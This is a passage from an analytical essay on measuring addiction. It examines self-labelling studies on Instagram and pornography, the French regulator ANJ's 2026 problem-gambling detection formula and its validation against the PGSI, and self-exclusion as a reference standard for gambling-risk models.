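Anderson and Wood also tested whether thinking about addiction changes how people describe themselves. They gave 824 adults who used Instagram every day a short exercise in reflecting on their use as an addiction. The exercise cited a warning by the US Surgeon General that frequent, excessive social media use is addictive. One randomly chosen group did the exercise before rating themselves, and the other rated themselves first.

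According to Net Influencer, participants who did the exercise first rated their addiction at 4.15 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.42 in the other group. A few minutes of reflection thus moved the average from below the midpoint to above it. Those who reflected first also felt less control over their use, blamed themselves more, and reported more past attempts to control it.

The result for past attempts is a particular problem for anyone who relies on self-report. Random assignment makes it likely that the two groups had made about the same number of attempts, and the exercise could not have changed that number. The difference must come from what people remembered or what they were willing to count as an attempt. Failing to cut down is one of the six Bergen symptoms, so the same framing could change people's symptom scores as well as whether they call themselves addicted. The experiment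 does not show which group answered more accurately, because the exercise may have reminded people of real attempts.

Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) describes the researchers' fear that people who believe they are addicted will assume they cannot stop and so find stopping harder. That is plausible, but ratings of felt control cannot confirm it, because someone may feel less in control after reading a warning and still scroll as much as before.

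Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage has the same influence on a larger scale. Between November 2021 and November 2024 they found 4,383 American articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". The comparison is limited, since a journalist writing about habits would seldom use the second phrase. But people do use the word "addicted" loosely. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, a 23-year-old calls herself addicted to her phone because she constantly worries about keeping it charged. In *Living through the COVID-19 pandemic in Mauritius*, 91% of respondents described themselves as addicted to Facebook, at a time when many people had few other ways to see their friends.

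If researchers use the label "addicted" as a reference standard, a change in how readily people apply it to themselves will change a detector's measured error. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users call themselves addicted, and a detector flags 40 of them and 60 of the others. Its measured false-positive rate is 6.7% (60 of 900). A health warning then leads another 50 users to adopt the label, 20 of whom the detector had already flagged. The rate falls to 4.7% (40 of 850), although neither the detector nor anyone's behaviour has changed.

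### Pornography and moral disapproval

Shame can have the same effect as a warning, and the best evidence comes from research on pornography. Grubbs, Perry and colleagues propose in *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence* that people come to feel addicted in two ways. Some have lost control of their use and notice it. Others believe that pornography is wrong, watch it anyway, and interpret the resulting distress as a sign of addiction. The researchers call this mismatch between belief and behaviour moral incongruence. Most of the studies they reviewed measured it by asking pornography users how strongly they disapproved of pornography.

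They combined the published correlations with perceived problems, meaning how far people felt addicted, out of control or distressed because of their use.

| Compared with perceived problems | Combined correlation | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Moral disapproval of one's own use | 0.58 | 3,408 |
| Religiousness | 0.30 | 6,642 |
| Amount of pornography used | 0.27 | 5,192 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, is 34% for disapproval and 7% for the amount of use. In one of the studies, 30.6% of Christian men who used pornography felt compulsive about it, compared with 14.7% of other men. In another, students at a religious university felt more compulsive than students at a secular one, although they watched less. In *Addiction or Transgression?*, Grubbs, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied 1,424 Americans who had used pornography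 in the past year and found that use was more closely associated with calling oneself addicted among more religious people.

The gap between 0.58 and 0.27 may overstate how much more closely perceived problems are tied to disapproval than to use. Many of the studies measured perceived problems with a questionnaire called the CPUI-9, which asks about distress as well as compulsion, and people who think pornography is wrong will naturally be upset at having watched it. Grubbs or his co-authors also produced five of the seven correlations with disapproval. The two from other research groups were lower, at 0.49 and 0.41. The second of these came from a study of 76 Malaysian men, in which the correlation with use was nearly as high (0.32). In two Polish samples that included people seeking treatment, the correlation with use was higher, at 0.41 and 0.45.

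The figure for use also depends on people's own estimates of how much they watched. Mahalingham (2022) warns that mood, faulty recall and question wording can all affect estimates of social media use, so a study may find a link with perceived use when there is none with actual use. Random errors would weaken a correlation. If people's estimates correlated with their actual use at only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.27 would correspond to a true one of 0.54, almost as high as the figure for disapproval. Errors that depend on mood could instead inflate the correlation, because people who feel addicted may overestimate how much they watch. Device logs could provide a direct measure of viewing.

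Follow-up studies provide a better test of whether feeling addicted reflects a loss of control. Grubbs and colleagues report that, among American students and adults, feeling addicted did not predict how much pornography people used a month or a year later. In the Malaysian study, it did not predict which men would fail when they tried to abstain for two weeks. This result is the most relevant because failing to abstain is close to what "loss of control" means, but 76 men are too few to rule out a moderate link. In *Evaluating Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence Model*, Lewczuk, Glica and colleagues (2020) found that moral incongruence, habits of use and poor self-regulation each contributed separately to people calling themselves addicted.

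### Whether the source of the distress matters

Someone who watches pornography once a month and feels desperate about it may still need help. Grubbs and colleagues agree, and describe such problems as real and consequential. They cite a six-year American study in which pornography use was associated with growing depression only in men who disapproved of it. They argue that treatment should depend on the kind of problem. A man who has lost control needs to change his behaviour, whereas a man who uses little pornography may need to resolve a conflict between his behaviour and his values. A therapist who confirms the second man's belief that he is an addict could make him worse.

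According to *The World Federation of Societies of Biological Psychiatry guidelines*, distress that comes exclusively from moral or religious concerns is not enough for a diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour disorder. Flagging the desperate monthly user is therefore a false positive if the detector's target is the disorder, but may be a true positive if the target is people who would benefit from talking to someone. In one survey that Grubbs and colleagues cite, about 13% of pornography users reported great distress without signs of compulsion, and about 12% reported both. The choice of target would therefore change how about half of the distressed users in that survey are classified, though the sample was not representative.

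The two routes to feeling addicted may also be harder to separate than the model implies. *Theoretical Assumptions on Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, a published reply to Grubbs and colleagues, questions whether they are theoretically distinct. Grubbs and colleagues concede that continuing to do something one finds morally distressing could count as a failure of self-control. Frankfurt's unwilling addict also objects to what he does, so some form of disapproval is part of the condition, and a researcher cannot simply subtract it as bias, even though a disapproving user's distress does not show whether he could stop.

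### People who reject the label

Self-labelling can also miss cases. Széll, Pócs and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom-based and self-identified pornography involvement*, compared the two measures in an online survey of about 8,700 Hungarian adults from 2018. Participants answered ten yes-or-no items about symptoms, adapted from the DSM-5 criteria for substance use disorders, and four or more counted as a case. They then answered a single question about whether they considered themselves addicted to pornography. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

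| | Four or more symptoms | Fewer than four |
|---|---|---|
| Calls themselves addicted | 152 | 118 |
| Does not | 267 | 8,163 |

If the symptom list is right, the label has a false-positive rate of only 1.4% but misses 64% of cases. The Instagram survey found many more people with the label than with a high symptom score, while the Hungarian survey found fewer. Anderson and Wood counted anyone who "somewhat" agreed and set a high threshold for symptoms, whereas Széll and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question and required four symptoms out of ten. These choices, rather than a difference in behaviour, may explain why only one survey suggests that people overestimate their addiction.

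Religiosity was associated with symptoms in the Hungarian data but not with calling oneself addicted, which seems to contradict the moral incongruence model. However, the symptom list includes unsuccessful attempts to cut down, and people who disapprove of pornography have more reason to try. The analysis of who called themselves addicted also adjusted for the number of symptoms. If disapproval leads people to report more symptoms, and the symptoms lead them to call themselves addicted, that adjustment would hide the effect of disapproval. The participants were also not very religious, averaging 2 on a scale from 1 to 10.

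The 267 people with symptoms but no label had just admitted to at least four symptoms, so it is hard to say they were in denial. Some may reasonably think that four out of ten falls short of addiction. People in complete denial would reject the symptoms too, so they would be among the 8,163 in the last cell, and comparing two self-reports cannot show how many of them there are.

Evidence that some people are addicted without calling themselves addicted has to come from other sources. Martín-María notes that people addicted to substances may take a long time to recognise the problem, or never do so. The cocaine users who insisted they were pressing both buttons equally were sincerely wrong about their own choices, and adolescents tend to report fewer signs of gaming disorder in themselves than their parents report in them. Rincón says that patients rarely come to a clinic because they think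 they are addicted to Instagram. They come about anxiety, depression or drugs, and the clinician then finds a problem with social media as well. Denial can also be half-deliberate. A 20-year-old in the smartphone study said of being addicted to her phone, "I know I am, but I kind of pretend I'm not."

### What a person's own account can establish

The question "Are you addicted?" combines several questions, some of which people can answer better than others. Only the person can say whether they disown the desire. A partner may see a man delete Instagram and reinstall it the next day, but he has to say whether he deleted it in disgust or because his phone was full. Questions about disowning a desire still need careful wording, because someone can think pornography is wrong and yet, on balance, be content to keep watching it.

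A person's memory of trying to stop is less authoritative, because a partner's account or a device log can sometimes conflict with it. The man also has little more evidence than an observer about whether he could have stopped, since he too knows only that he gave in.

Researchers could ask these questions separately and leave the word "addicted" until the end. Széll and colleagues put the label last, but the ten symptom items before it may have influenced how people answered it, much as the reflection exercise did. Researchers could also randomise the order, as Anderson and Wood did. If people who see the word first report more failed attempts to stop than people who see it last, at least one group's answers are wrong on average, and the gap shows how much the word alone can change reports of that symptom. The same precautions would help in studies of people who call themselves addicted to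 a chatbot.

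## The French gambling regulator's algorithm

Online gambling leaves a record that does not depend on what a player remembers or admits. French operators must give the national regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux (ANJ), data on every deposit, withdrawal and bet. Since 2019 they have also had to identify customers whose gambling is "excessive or pathological" and help them moderate it. In May 2026 ANJ adopted a formula that flags such customers from their account data and offered it to operators as an optional tool. ANJ checked the formula by comparing its scores with players' answers to a questionnaire, so the reference standard was still self-report.

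### How the formula scores a player

ANJ's *Decision n°2026-118 du 19 mai 2026* (2026) sets out 23 indicators in five families. The formula covers six months and gives each player one score at each operator.

| Family | Examples of indicators | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Deposits, losses, cancelled withdrawals | 10 |
| Frequency | Days played, hours of the day with a bet | 1 |
| Betting activity | Number of bets, sudden increases | 1 |
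| Limits | Raising a limit the player had set | 1 |
| Accounts | Self-exclusions, number of accounts | 3 |

Each family score is meant to run from 0 to about 100. The formula multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and divides by 10. The cutoff for excessive gambling is 24, which a player can reach with the money family score alone.

One of the money indicators is for chasing losses, which means paying in more to win back what one has lost. The formula takes every run of three consecutive deposits. If the first and third are t hours apart, and t is less than 24, the run scores

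2 × (1 − t/24)

Three deposits spanning six hours score 1.5 points, and three spanning two hours score 1.83. A fourth deposit on the same day creates a second, overlapping run. Deposits less than five minutes apart with no betting in between count as one, so that a customer paying with several small prepaid cards does not appear to be chasing losses. But timing is only a proxy for motive, so someone who tops up before each of three football matches scores the same as someone who deposits at the same times to win back losses.

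Another indicator is the number of "lost deposits", the player's net loss divided by their average deposit. A player who loses €600 and usually pays in €20 has lost 30 deposits. ANJ prefers this to the loss in euros because it has no information about what players can afford. If n is the number of deposits, c the chasing points and L the lost deposits, the deposit score is

√(n + 2c + 3L)

The other terms in the money family cover cancelled withdrawals and days or weeks with unusually many or large deposits. If someone makes three deposits in six hours and loses them all, the deposits add 3 to the sum under the root, the chasing adds 3, and the losses add 9. The formula's result therefore depends mainly on how many deposits a player loses, and much less on how quickly the deposits follow one another.

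The following examples, which are not in the decision, show how this affects the flags. Each player has one account, open for all 184 days of the second half of 2025, and has never changed a limit or self-excluded. The first three place one €5 bet a day for 144 consecutive days. The fourth places one bet a week for ten weeks.

| Player | Deposits | Net loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in €5 every day and loses it | 144 | €720 | 25.3 |
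| Pays in €40 every eight days and loses it | 18 | €720 | 9.8 |
| Pays in €5 every day, wins back €720 on the last day and withdraws it | 144 | €0 | 13.3 |
| Pays in €5,000 once a week and loses it | 10 | €50,000 | 6.6 |

Only the first player is above the cutoff. He could be a pensioner who likes a small daily bet on the horses, and his record doesn't show whether he could stop. The second player places the same bets and loses the same amount, but tops up his account less often. The third has the same record as the first, except for a lucky last day. The fourth may be rich, or he may have gambled away his house. ANJ still has a reason for its choice, since a player who keeps topping up may be spending more than he planned. A fixed limit in euros would also flag wealthy players and miss poor ones.

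The account family includes self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks to be barred for a set period. This can be a sign of trouble and also an exercise of control. A single year-long exclusion during the six months adds 11.25 points to the total, nearly half of the cutoff. ANJ notes that exclusion also tends to lower the other scores, because the player cannot gamble. A correction factor partly offsets this by raising the scores of people who could play for only part of the period.

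ANJ gave betting activity a low weight partly to avoid high scores for professional poker players and people who place many small bets in a short time. However, one of the published formulas seems to work against this. For each day of play, the formula for the frequency family takes the number of different hours in which the player bet, subtracts one and squares the result. It then adds up these squares and divides by three. Someone who bets in four different hours on each of 100 days gets 300 from this term, on a scale that is supposed to end near 100. This adds 30 points to the total score, enough for a flag even if the player has lost nothing. Several neighbouring formulas take the square root of such a sum. If this one did too, the term would add 1 point, which fits ANJ's remark that frequency only modestly refines the prediction. The published version may therefore contain a mistake,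 and an operator who applied it literally would flag many more people than ANJ intended.

### What the 600,000 flags show

When it launched the tool, ANJ (2026) announced that the algorithm had identified 600,000 players as highly likely to be problem gamblers in the second half of 2025. They made up 8.7% of registered players, which implies a total of about 6.9 million. ANJ described 300,000 of the 600,000 as so clearly at risk that operators must identify them. Operators had identified 89,000 excessive gamblers in 2025, up from 31,000 in 2024.

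The announcement classes players as recreational, moderate-risk, excessive or clearly excessive. The decision gives only the cutoff of 24, so outsiders cannot work out what separates the 300,000 from the other flagged players.

The algorithm flagged 511,000 more people than the operators identified (600,000 against 89,000), but this is the number of problem gamblers the operators missed only if every flag was correct and the algorithm also flagged everyone the operators identified. Operators missed at least 85% of cases if the algorithm is the reference standard, but if the operators are, at least 511,000 of the algorithm's flags are false positives, and its false-positive rate is at least 7.5%. As with the Japanese parents and children, we cannot tell from the totals which of the two is closer to the truth.

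The 89,000 are the players whom operators identified with their own methods, although Pollard (2026), in the trade press, treats the figure as the current estimate of problem gamblers in France and remarks that no reasons were given for the discrepancy. The figure almost tripled in a year, which ANJ presents as an improvement in the operators' systems and not as a sudden spread of addiction. The 600,000 could also include some people more than once, because the formula scores a player separately at each operator and the announcement does not explain how ANJ counted someone flagged at two of them. Separate scoring can also miss a heavy gambler who spreads his play across several sites.

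ANJ says that the algorithm is not designed to count problem gamblers exactly or to estimate prevalence as a population survey does. But in the headline of the same announcement, it refers to "an alarming and rising number of problem gamblers", and in its annual report, ANJ (2026) presents the tool as a way to estimate how many excessive players each operator has among its customers. Such an estimate requires the algorithm's error rates, because the same 600,000 flags are compatible with very different numbers of excessive gamblers. The next table assumes, for illustration only, that the algorithm detects 80% of excessive gamblers.

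| Share of registered players who are excessive gamblers | False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.2% | 490,000 | 18% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 324,000 | 46% |
| 8% | 2.5% | 159,000 | 74% |

ANJ also reports that the flagged players generated €1.2 billion, or 60% of gross gaming revenue (stakes minus winnings). The formula selects people who make many deposits and lose them, so they would account for a large share of revenue even if none had lost control. PressGiochi's *Francia, ANJ* (2026) puts the share from excessive gamblers in 2019 at 20.7%, with a further 17.6% from other problem gamblers. The difference between 20.7% and 60% does not establish a trend, because the 60% figure covers only gambling through accounts and comes from a new method.

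ANJ has since used its flag to describe types of bet. *ANJ Finds Bettors It Flags as Excessive Place Up to 89%* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that bettors flagged as excessive place up to 89% of stakes on half, quarter and set bets. These bets concern part of a match, so they pay out sooner and leave time for another bet or deposit, which may well make them more harmful. But the formula counts bets, deposits and hours of play, so part of the association between these bets and the flag would exist even if the bets did no harm.

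The algorithm is better suited to tracking trends, which is one of ANJ's stated purposes. A detector with a constant false-positive rate can show whether a problem is growing even if its estimate of the level is wrong. ANJ reports that the number of flagged players has risen faster than the number of players since 2023. The difficulty will come in 2027, when ANJ can start comparing operators' counts with the algorithm's. An operator that wanted fewer flags could raise its minimum deposit from €5 to €40, which would make the first player in the earlier table look like the second even if their bets stayed the same.

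### The check against the PGSI

ANJ used the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a questionnaire published in Canada in 2001. Its nine items ask how often, in the past 12 months, people bet more than they could afford, needed larger bets for the same excitement, returned to win back their losses, or borrowed money to gamble. They also cover guilt, health and financial problems, criticism from others, and whether the person felt they might have a problem. Each answer scores from 0 to 3. A total of 3 to 7 counts as moderate risk, and 8 or more as problem gambling, which the French version calls excessive.

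In the summer of 2025, 1,244 online gamblers answered the PGSI, and ANJ compared their answers with the scores the algorithm gave their accounts. While this work was under way, ANJ's chair wrote in Focus Gaming News' *Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin* that the first results "appear to be very positive". The decision of May 2026 left the results for a later publication. In its annual report a month later, ANJ says that the algorithm performs well in finding players at "moderate to high" risk while limiting errors among those at low or no risk. ANJ also says that performance is stable across lottery games, sports betting, horse racing and poker, and fair with respect to sex, age, education and occupation. Its account of the validation gives no sensitivity, specificity or number of cases, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it, even with the PGSI as the standard.

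The phrase "moderate to high" matters because the cutoff of 24 is for excessive gambling. Suppose 100 of 1,000 players score at least 3 on the PGSI, and 30 of those score at least 8. The algorithm flags 87 people: all of the 30, 50 of the other 70, and 7 of the remaining 900. If the target is moderate-to-high risk, its false-positive rate is 0.8% and 92% of its flags are right. If the target is excessive gambling, the rate is 5.9% and only 34% of the flags are right. The algorithm could therefore perform well on the first target even if most of the announced "problem gamblers" are people at moderate risk.

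The claims about fairness and stability also need more detail. If 8.7% of the panel were cases, it would contain about 108 cases, an average of 27 for each of the four types of gambling. An algorithm that found 22 of 27 would have an observed sensitivity of 81%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 92%. ANJ may have recruited extra problem gamblers to avoid such small samples, but then the proportion of correct flags in the panel would not apply to ordinary customers.

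ANJ ran the validation internally, supervised by four researchers who are well qualified to judge the method, as all have co-written work on detecting problem gambling from account data. One of them, Jean-Michel Costes, also sits on the board that adopted the formula. The validation was meant both to measure the algorithm's performance and to improve its settings. If ANJ used the same 1,244 players for both, the measured performance will be somewhat too good, because the settings will partly fit the peculiarities of that panel.

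The PGSI and the algorithm can disagree without either being wrong. The questionnaire covers a year of every kind of gambling, including casinos and scratch cards bought in a shop, while the algorithm covers only six months of gambling with one operator. A man who ruined himself financially at a casino in the spring and now places a small bet online each weekend would have a high PGSI score and a low account score.

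### What agreement with the PGSI can prove

ANJ calls the PGSI its "gold standard", but its earlier guidance to operators is more cautious. ANJ (2024) says that a player who counts as excessive on the PGSI can be described as "probably pathological", and that the difference between excessive and pathological gambling is partly one of severity. "Probably" implies that a clinician might disagree, and ANJ's description of the validation doesn't say how often that happens. The rate of disagreement limits what any validation against the PGSI can show. If clinicians would diagnose only half of the people who score 8 or more, an algorithm could agree perfectly with the PGSI and half of the people it flagged would still be false positives by the clinicians' standard.

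The items give some reason to expect disagreement, because none covers failed attempts to stop. Someone whose partner objects to all gambling could report constant criticism (3 points), constant guilt (3) and often feeling that he might have a problem (2), for a total of 8 without any loss of control. The research on pornography found that disapproval can make people feel addicted in a similar way. But a willing addict with a large income and no critics might score close to zero.

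ANJ may not be trying to detect compulsion in the strict sense. ANJ (2024) describes the gambling it wants to preserve as a moderate and controlled leisure activity that suits the person's finances and takes account of the vulnerability of some groups. The PGSI measures harm and financial strain fairly directly, and these may matter more to a regulator than whether the gambler could have stopped. But the legal duty also covers loss of control, and agreement with the PGSI is only an indirect check that a detector identifies it.

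French researchers have used the PGSI as a reference tool for years. The gambling observatory (ODJ) and ANJ's predecessor, ARJEL, set out to sort players into three risk categories from regulatory data. They called the PGSI result the "diagnosis" that the model should predict. *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems* (Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues, 2022) describes a screening model built from the account data of two random samples of French online gamblers. Gaëlle Challet-Bouju, one of the paper's authors, later joined ANJ's committee.

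The abstract *Facteurs de risque et facteurs associés au jeu problématique ou pathologique* describes another such model, which has a sensitivity of 80%. Problem gambling was defined as a PGSI score of 5 or more, and 17.9% of the players studied met that definition. The usual cutoff of 8 would give fewer cases and different error rates. The model's risk factors included losing more than €45 a month, playing more than 60 sessions a month, being male and being under 28. Including sex and age probably makes the model more accurate on average, but two people with identical accounts can get different results because one is 27 and the other 28. ANJ's formula uses neither age nor sex.

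### Medical diagnoses in Spain

Spain's regulator has chosen a reference standard closer to the clinic. In an interview in ANJ's annual report, its director general, Mikel Arana Etxezarreta, explains that a decree of 2023 obliged operators to detect risky gambling but left them to define it. Nearly two-thirds of them flag under 1% of their players, while six flag more than 4%. These operators may have different customers, or they may have drawn the line in different places, and their own figures cannot show which. The decree therefore also provides for a single mechanism that every operator must use. (ANJ mentions a similar initiative in the Netherlands.)

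To build the mechanism, the Spanish regulator obtained 506 medical diagnoses from two associations of recovering gamblers and Bellvitge University Hospital, all for people who had been treated for gambling addiction and whose online gambling appeared in its database. It also used the nine DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder, of which a diagnosis requires at least four within 12 months. As ANJ presents it, this is a stronger basis than a questionnaire in one respect, because a clinician has looked at each case.

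The diagnoses are more useful for estimating sensitivity than the false-positive rate, since all 506 people are cases. The sensitivity estimate may still be too high, because people who reach treatment tend to be severely affected and easier to detect. To estimate the false-positive rate, the regulator also needs people without the disorder. It could use all other registered players, assuming very few of them are undiagnosed cases. That would overstate the rate only slightly if the disorder is rare. But it would not help with the players near the boundary, whom no clinician has seen.

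### A dispute over 29 players

French operators can be fined for failing to identify excessive gamblers, so someone has to decide whether a given customer was one. In July 2026 ANJ's sanctions committee, which is separate from the board that brings the charges, ruled on such a case. ANJ's *Affaire n° 2026/031* (2026) does not name the company. The events took place between October 2023 and March 2024, before the algorithm existed, and investigators used an earlier formula with seven indicators:

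- frequency of deposits
- number of lost deposits
- frequency of play
- number of bets
- changes to limits
- self-exclusions
- number of accounts

They scored all of the company's players, examined the 30 with the highest scores, and charged the company over 29 of them.

The company first argued that it could not have broken a duty to identify excessive or pathological gambling, because French law does not define it. The committee replied that the law refers to a framework the health minister issued in 2021, and found this clear enough. The framework describes the duty as detecting "a manifest loss of control" or a marked level of risk, and lists signs that operators can use.

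The company then disputed the indicators. It argued that the number of bets is not evidence of a problem, and that the investigators had inflated this number because the system records a change to an existing bet as a cancellation followed by a new bet. The committee accepted the count as a measure of how often a player acts. The company also objected to using self-exclusions from before the period under investigation, but the committee held that a recent one could indicate an established problem. In general, the committee judged the indicators relevant because they matched those in the official framework.

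On this basis it upheld all 29 failures. The company had not identified six of the players at all and had rated the risk too low for 23 others. It had also failed to give 25 of the players adequate help, and some had received only automatic emails.

The ruling mentions no interview, questionnaire or diagnosis for any of the 29 players. The committee inferred their condition from signs in their accounts, which it checked against the official list. It may well have been right about these players, who had the most extreme scores of all the company's customers and together lost €683,355 in six months, about €23,600 each. Flags at the very top of a ranking are the most likely to be right under almost any definition, so the case doesn't show how accurate the flags are for players just above a cutoff.

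ANJ argued that failures in almost the whole sample showed a structural fault in how the company treated excessive gamblers. The committee rejected this because ANJ had not compared the 30 players with others above a given score, or related them to the number of players the company had identified and how it had helped them. In statistical terms, the ruling means that a sample of the most extreme cases does not show a detector's miss rate among all cases.

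The company said that the 29 players' net losses had fallen by an average of 28% between the 90 days before and the 90 days after, and took this as proof that its measures worked. This is weak evidence, because people selected for an exceptionally bad half-year will usually lose less afterwards, whether or not anyone helps them.

The official who prepared the case had proposed a fine of €150,000. ANJ asked for a fine at least equal to the players' total losses, and suggested that it could reach several million euros. The committee set the fine at €500,000, and the company had two months to appeal.

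During the proceedings the company said that it had identified and supported 5,135 excessive or pathological gamblers, and later, after improving its algorithm and enlarging its team, more than 30,000. The committee counted the improvements in the company's favour but did not think they excused the failures. The law requires operators to identify excessive gamblers, and the company was accused only of missing some, so the committee did not have to decide how many of the 30,000 had been flagged correctly. Wrongly flagging a customer does little harm if it leads only to a phone call, but ANJ's list of possible measures also includes closing the account.

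## Self-exclusion and later outcomes as the standard

The French formula includes self-exclusion as one sign among many. Online gambling sites keep a record of every customer who self-excludes, and several research teams have used that record as the reference standard for training models to tell these customers from others.

One attraction of using self-exclusion as the standard is that the record covers every customer. By contrast, Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues (2020) point out in *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers* that only 2% of 100,000 subscribers to the betting company bwin completed a screening questionnaire in an earlier study. Players who self-exclude also give something up. In British Columbia, where Finkenwirth and colleagues work, the shortest ban at the time was six months. Self-exclusion also resembles what an unwilling addict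 would do, since a person who wants to bet but bars himself from betting is acting against his own desire.

### Models that recognise self-excluders

*Predicting self-exclusion status in online gambling data via machine learning algorithms* (2019), a conference abstract, compares 1,323 self-excluders with 3,000 other customers of PlayNow, a gambling site owned by the province of British Columbia. Six versions of the model reached an area under the curve of 75 to 79%. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen self-excluder scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison customer. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking 100%.

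Finkenwirth and colleagues published a larger study, with 2,157 self-excluders and 17,526 other customers. They gave the model 20 measures of each person's play over a year, such as days gambled, bets per session and net loss, and tested it on customers it had not been trained on. The area under the curve was 75%. At the cutoff they used, the model flagged 69% of the self-excluders and 35% of the other customers. Applied to the full sample, those rates give about 1,490 flagged self-excluders and 6,130 other flagged customers, so about one in five flagged customers would be a self-excluder. The researchers looked for a natural gap in the scores that might separate a high-risk group and found none.

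The model may also have learned to recognise the ban. A customer counted as a self-excluder if they had enrolled at any time before or during the year of data, and a ban keeps people off the site. The self-excluders gambled on fewer days than the others (48 against 59 on average), though they placed far more bets on the days they played. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by studying which behaviour came before self-exclusion, using data from three platforms in six countries. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* cites Hopfgartner's work among the studies showing that tracking data can predict self-exclusion "quite accurately".

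Models do much worse when they have to separate self-excluders by motive. Luquiens, Vendryes and colleagues (2018), in *Description and assessment of trustability of motives for self-exclusion*, studied 1,996 online poker players who had given a reason for excluding themselves. According to Finkenwirth and colleagues, the best of three models distinguished players who cited gambling problems from those who cited commercial reasons with an area under the curve of only 57%. Finkenwirth and colleagues favour the explanation that the stated reasons are a poor guide to who has a gambling problem, because someone who complains about the website may have one too. Another possible explanation is that betting records show who plays heavily before leaving but not who has lost control, which would be a problem for any detector that relies on them.

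Gamblers would want a somewhat better detector than the Canadian one. In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) showed 107 Canadian online gamblers the error rates of 36 imaginary detectors and asked which were good enough to use. Their answers implied a minimum sensitivity of about 74% and a minimum specificity of about 69%. The researchers deliberately didn't tell them how common gambling problems are. At a base rate of 5%, about nine of every ten flags from a detector that just met both minimums would be wrong, and the participants might have set higher minimums if they had known that.

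### Who self-excludes and who does not

Self-exclusion misses most people with gambling problems, even where it is easy to do. In Sweden, a single request blocks a person from all licensed operators, for as little as a month. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) surveyed 1,505 web panel members who had gambled in the past year and asked whether they had ever used the service, which began in 2019.

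| PGSI score | Gamblers | Ever self-excluded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 17 | 2% |
| 1 to 2 | 272 | 10 | 4% |
| 3 to 7 | 189 | 32 | 17% |
| 8 or more | 198 | 75 | 38% |

Among those who scored as problem gamblers, 62% had never excluded themselves. The share is probably higher where people have to exclude themselves from each site separately. *Self-Exclusion among Online Poker Gamblers* calls self-exclusion considerably under-used and lists complicated enrolment and poor information among the barriers.

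Of the 134 self-excluders in the table, 27 (20%) scored below 3 on the PGSI. The PGSI covers only the past 12 months, so some of them may have had a serious problem in 2019 and recovered. Finkenwirth and colleagues cite a study of 269 self-excluders in British Columbia in which 74% scored as problem gamblers and about a quarter did not.

In *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, Catania and Griffiths (2021) conclude that self-exclusion is not a reliable proxy for problem gambling. They examined 7,732 British customers of the operator Unibet who had chosen a six-month exclusion. About 19% had been active for less than a day, and half excluded themselves within a week. On average, they had spent far less than a group of 141 customers who closed their accounts after telling Unibet they were addicted. Catania and Griffiths also cite a survey in which 26% of self-excluders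 said they did it because they were annoyed with the operator.

The annoyed customers support that conclusion, but a short history with one operator is weaker evidence. A man who has already barred himself from his usual sites might relapse, open an account elsewhere, lose his wages and exclude himself the same night. He would appear in the data as a customer with less than a day of activity.

Some people exclude themselves for the sake of someone else. *Exploring the Users' Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder* reports that users of the Swedish service said it played a part in their relationships, or let them prove they were willing to quit. The exclusion record is the same whether a man signs up to reassure his wife or because he is desperate to stop.

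Breaking a self-exclusion may be a better sign of compulsion than starting one, because it combines a wish to stop with a failure to do so. In the Swedish survey, 49% of self-excluders had gambled during their ban. Of these, 89% scored 3 or more on the PGSI, compared with 69% of the other self-excluders. This sign is hard to use in building a model, because an operator can't see the bets that its excluded customers place on a foreign site.

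### How undeclared cases inflate the false-positive rate

A model builder who uses self-exclusion as the reference standard counts every player who has not self-excluded as a non-case. Suppose 5% of 10,000 players are compulsive, and a random tenth of the compulsive players exclude themselves. Suppose also that the detector has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Players | Number | Flagged |
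|---|---|---|
| Compulsive, self-excluded | 50 | 35 |
| Compulsive, not self-excluded | 450 | 315 |
| Not compulsive | 9,500 | 475 |

The detector flags 790 of the 9,950 players who have not excluded themselves, so its measured false-positive rate is 7.9%, but 315 of those 790 players are compulsive. Using self-exclusion as the standard has a much larger effect on positive predictive value. Of all 825 players flagged, only 35 (4%) have excluded themselves, whereas 350 (42%) are compulsive.

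The example assumes that only compulsive players exclude themselves, and that compulsive players who do so are no easier to detect than those who don't. Both assumptions are doubtful, but if they are false, the error is mostly in measured sensitivity. If 18 players who are not compulsive also exclude themselves, they make up about a quarter of self-excluders, as in British Columbia, and measured sensitivity falls from 70% to about 53%. If the self-excluders are instead the most severe cases and the detector finds 90% of them, measured sensitivity rises to 90%. The measured false-positive rate stays between 7.8% and 8.0% in both cases.

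The measured false positive rate is stable because so few players exclude themselves that those who don't make up nearly the whole customer base. The rate is therefore close to the share of all players whom the detector flags, here 8.25%, which an operator could calculate without any reference standard.

Undeclared cases in the comparison group explain little of the Canadian model's high false-positive rate. If 5% of the group were compulsive and the model flagged 69% of them too, the rate among the rest would be about 33% instead of 35%.

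### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Statisticians call data of this kind positive and unlabelled. Some cases are labelled, and the unlabelled people include both cases and non-cases. Methods for such data account for this mixture instead of assuming that all unlabelled people are non-cases.

The simplest method makes the same two assumptions as the example. Only compulsive players exclude themselves, and every compulsive player has the same chance, c, of doing so, whatever their betting record looks like. Then for any record

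P(self-excluded | record) = c × P(compulsive | record)

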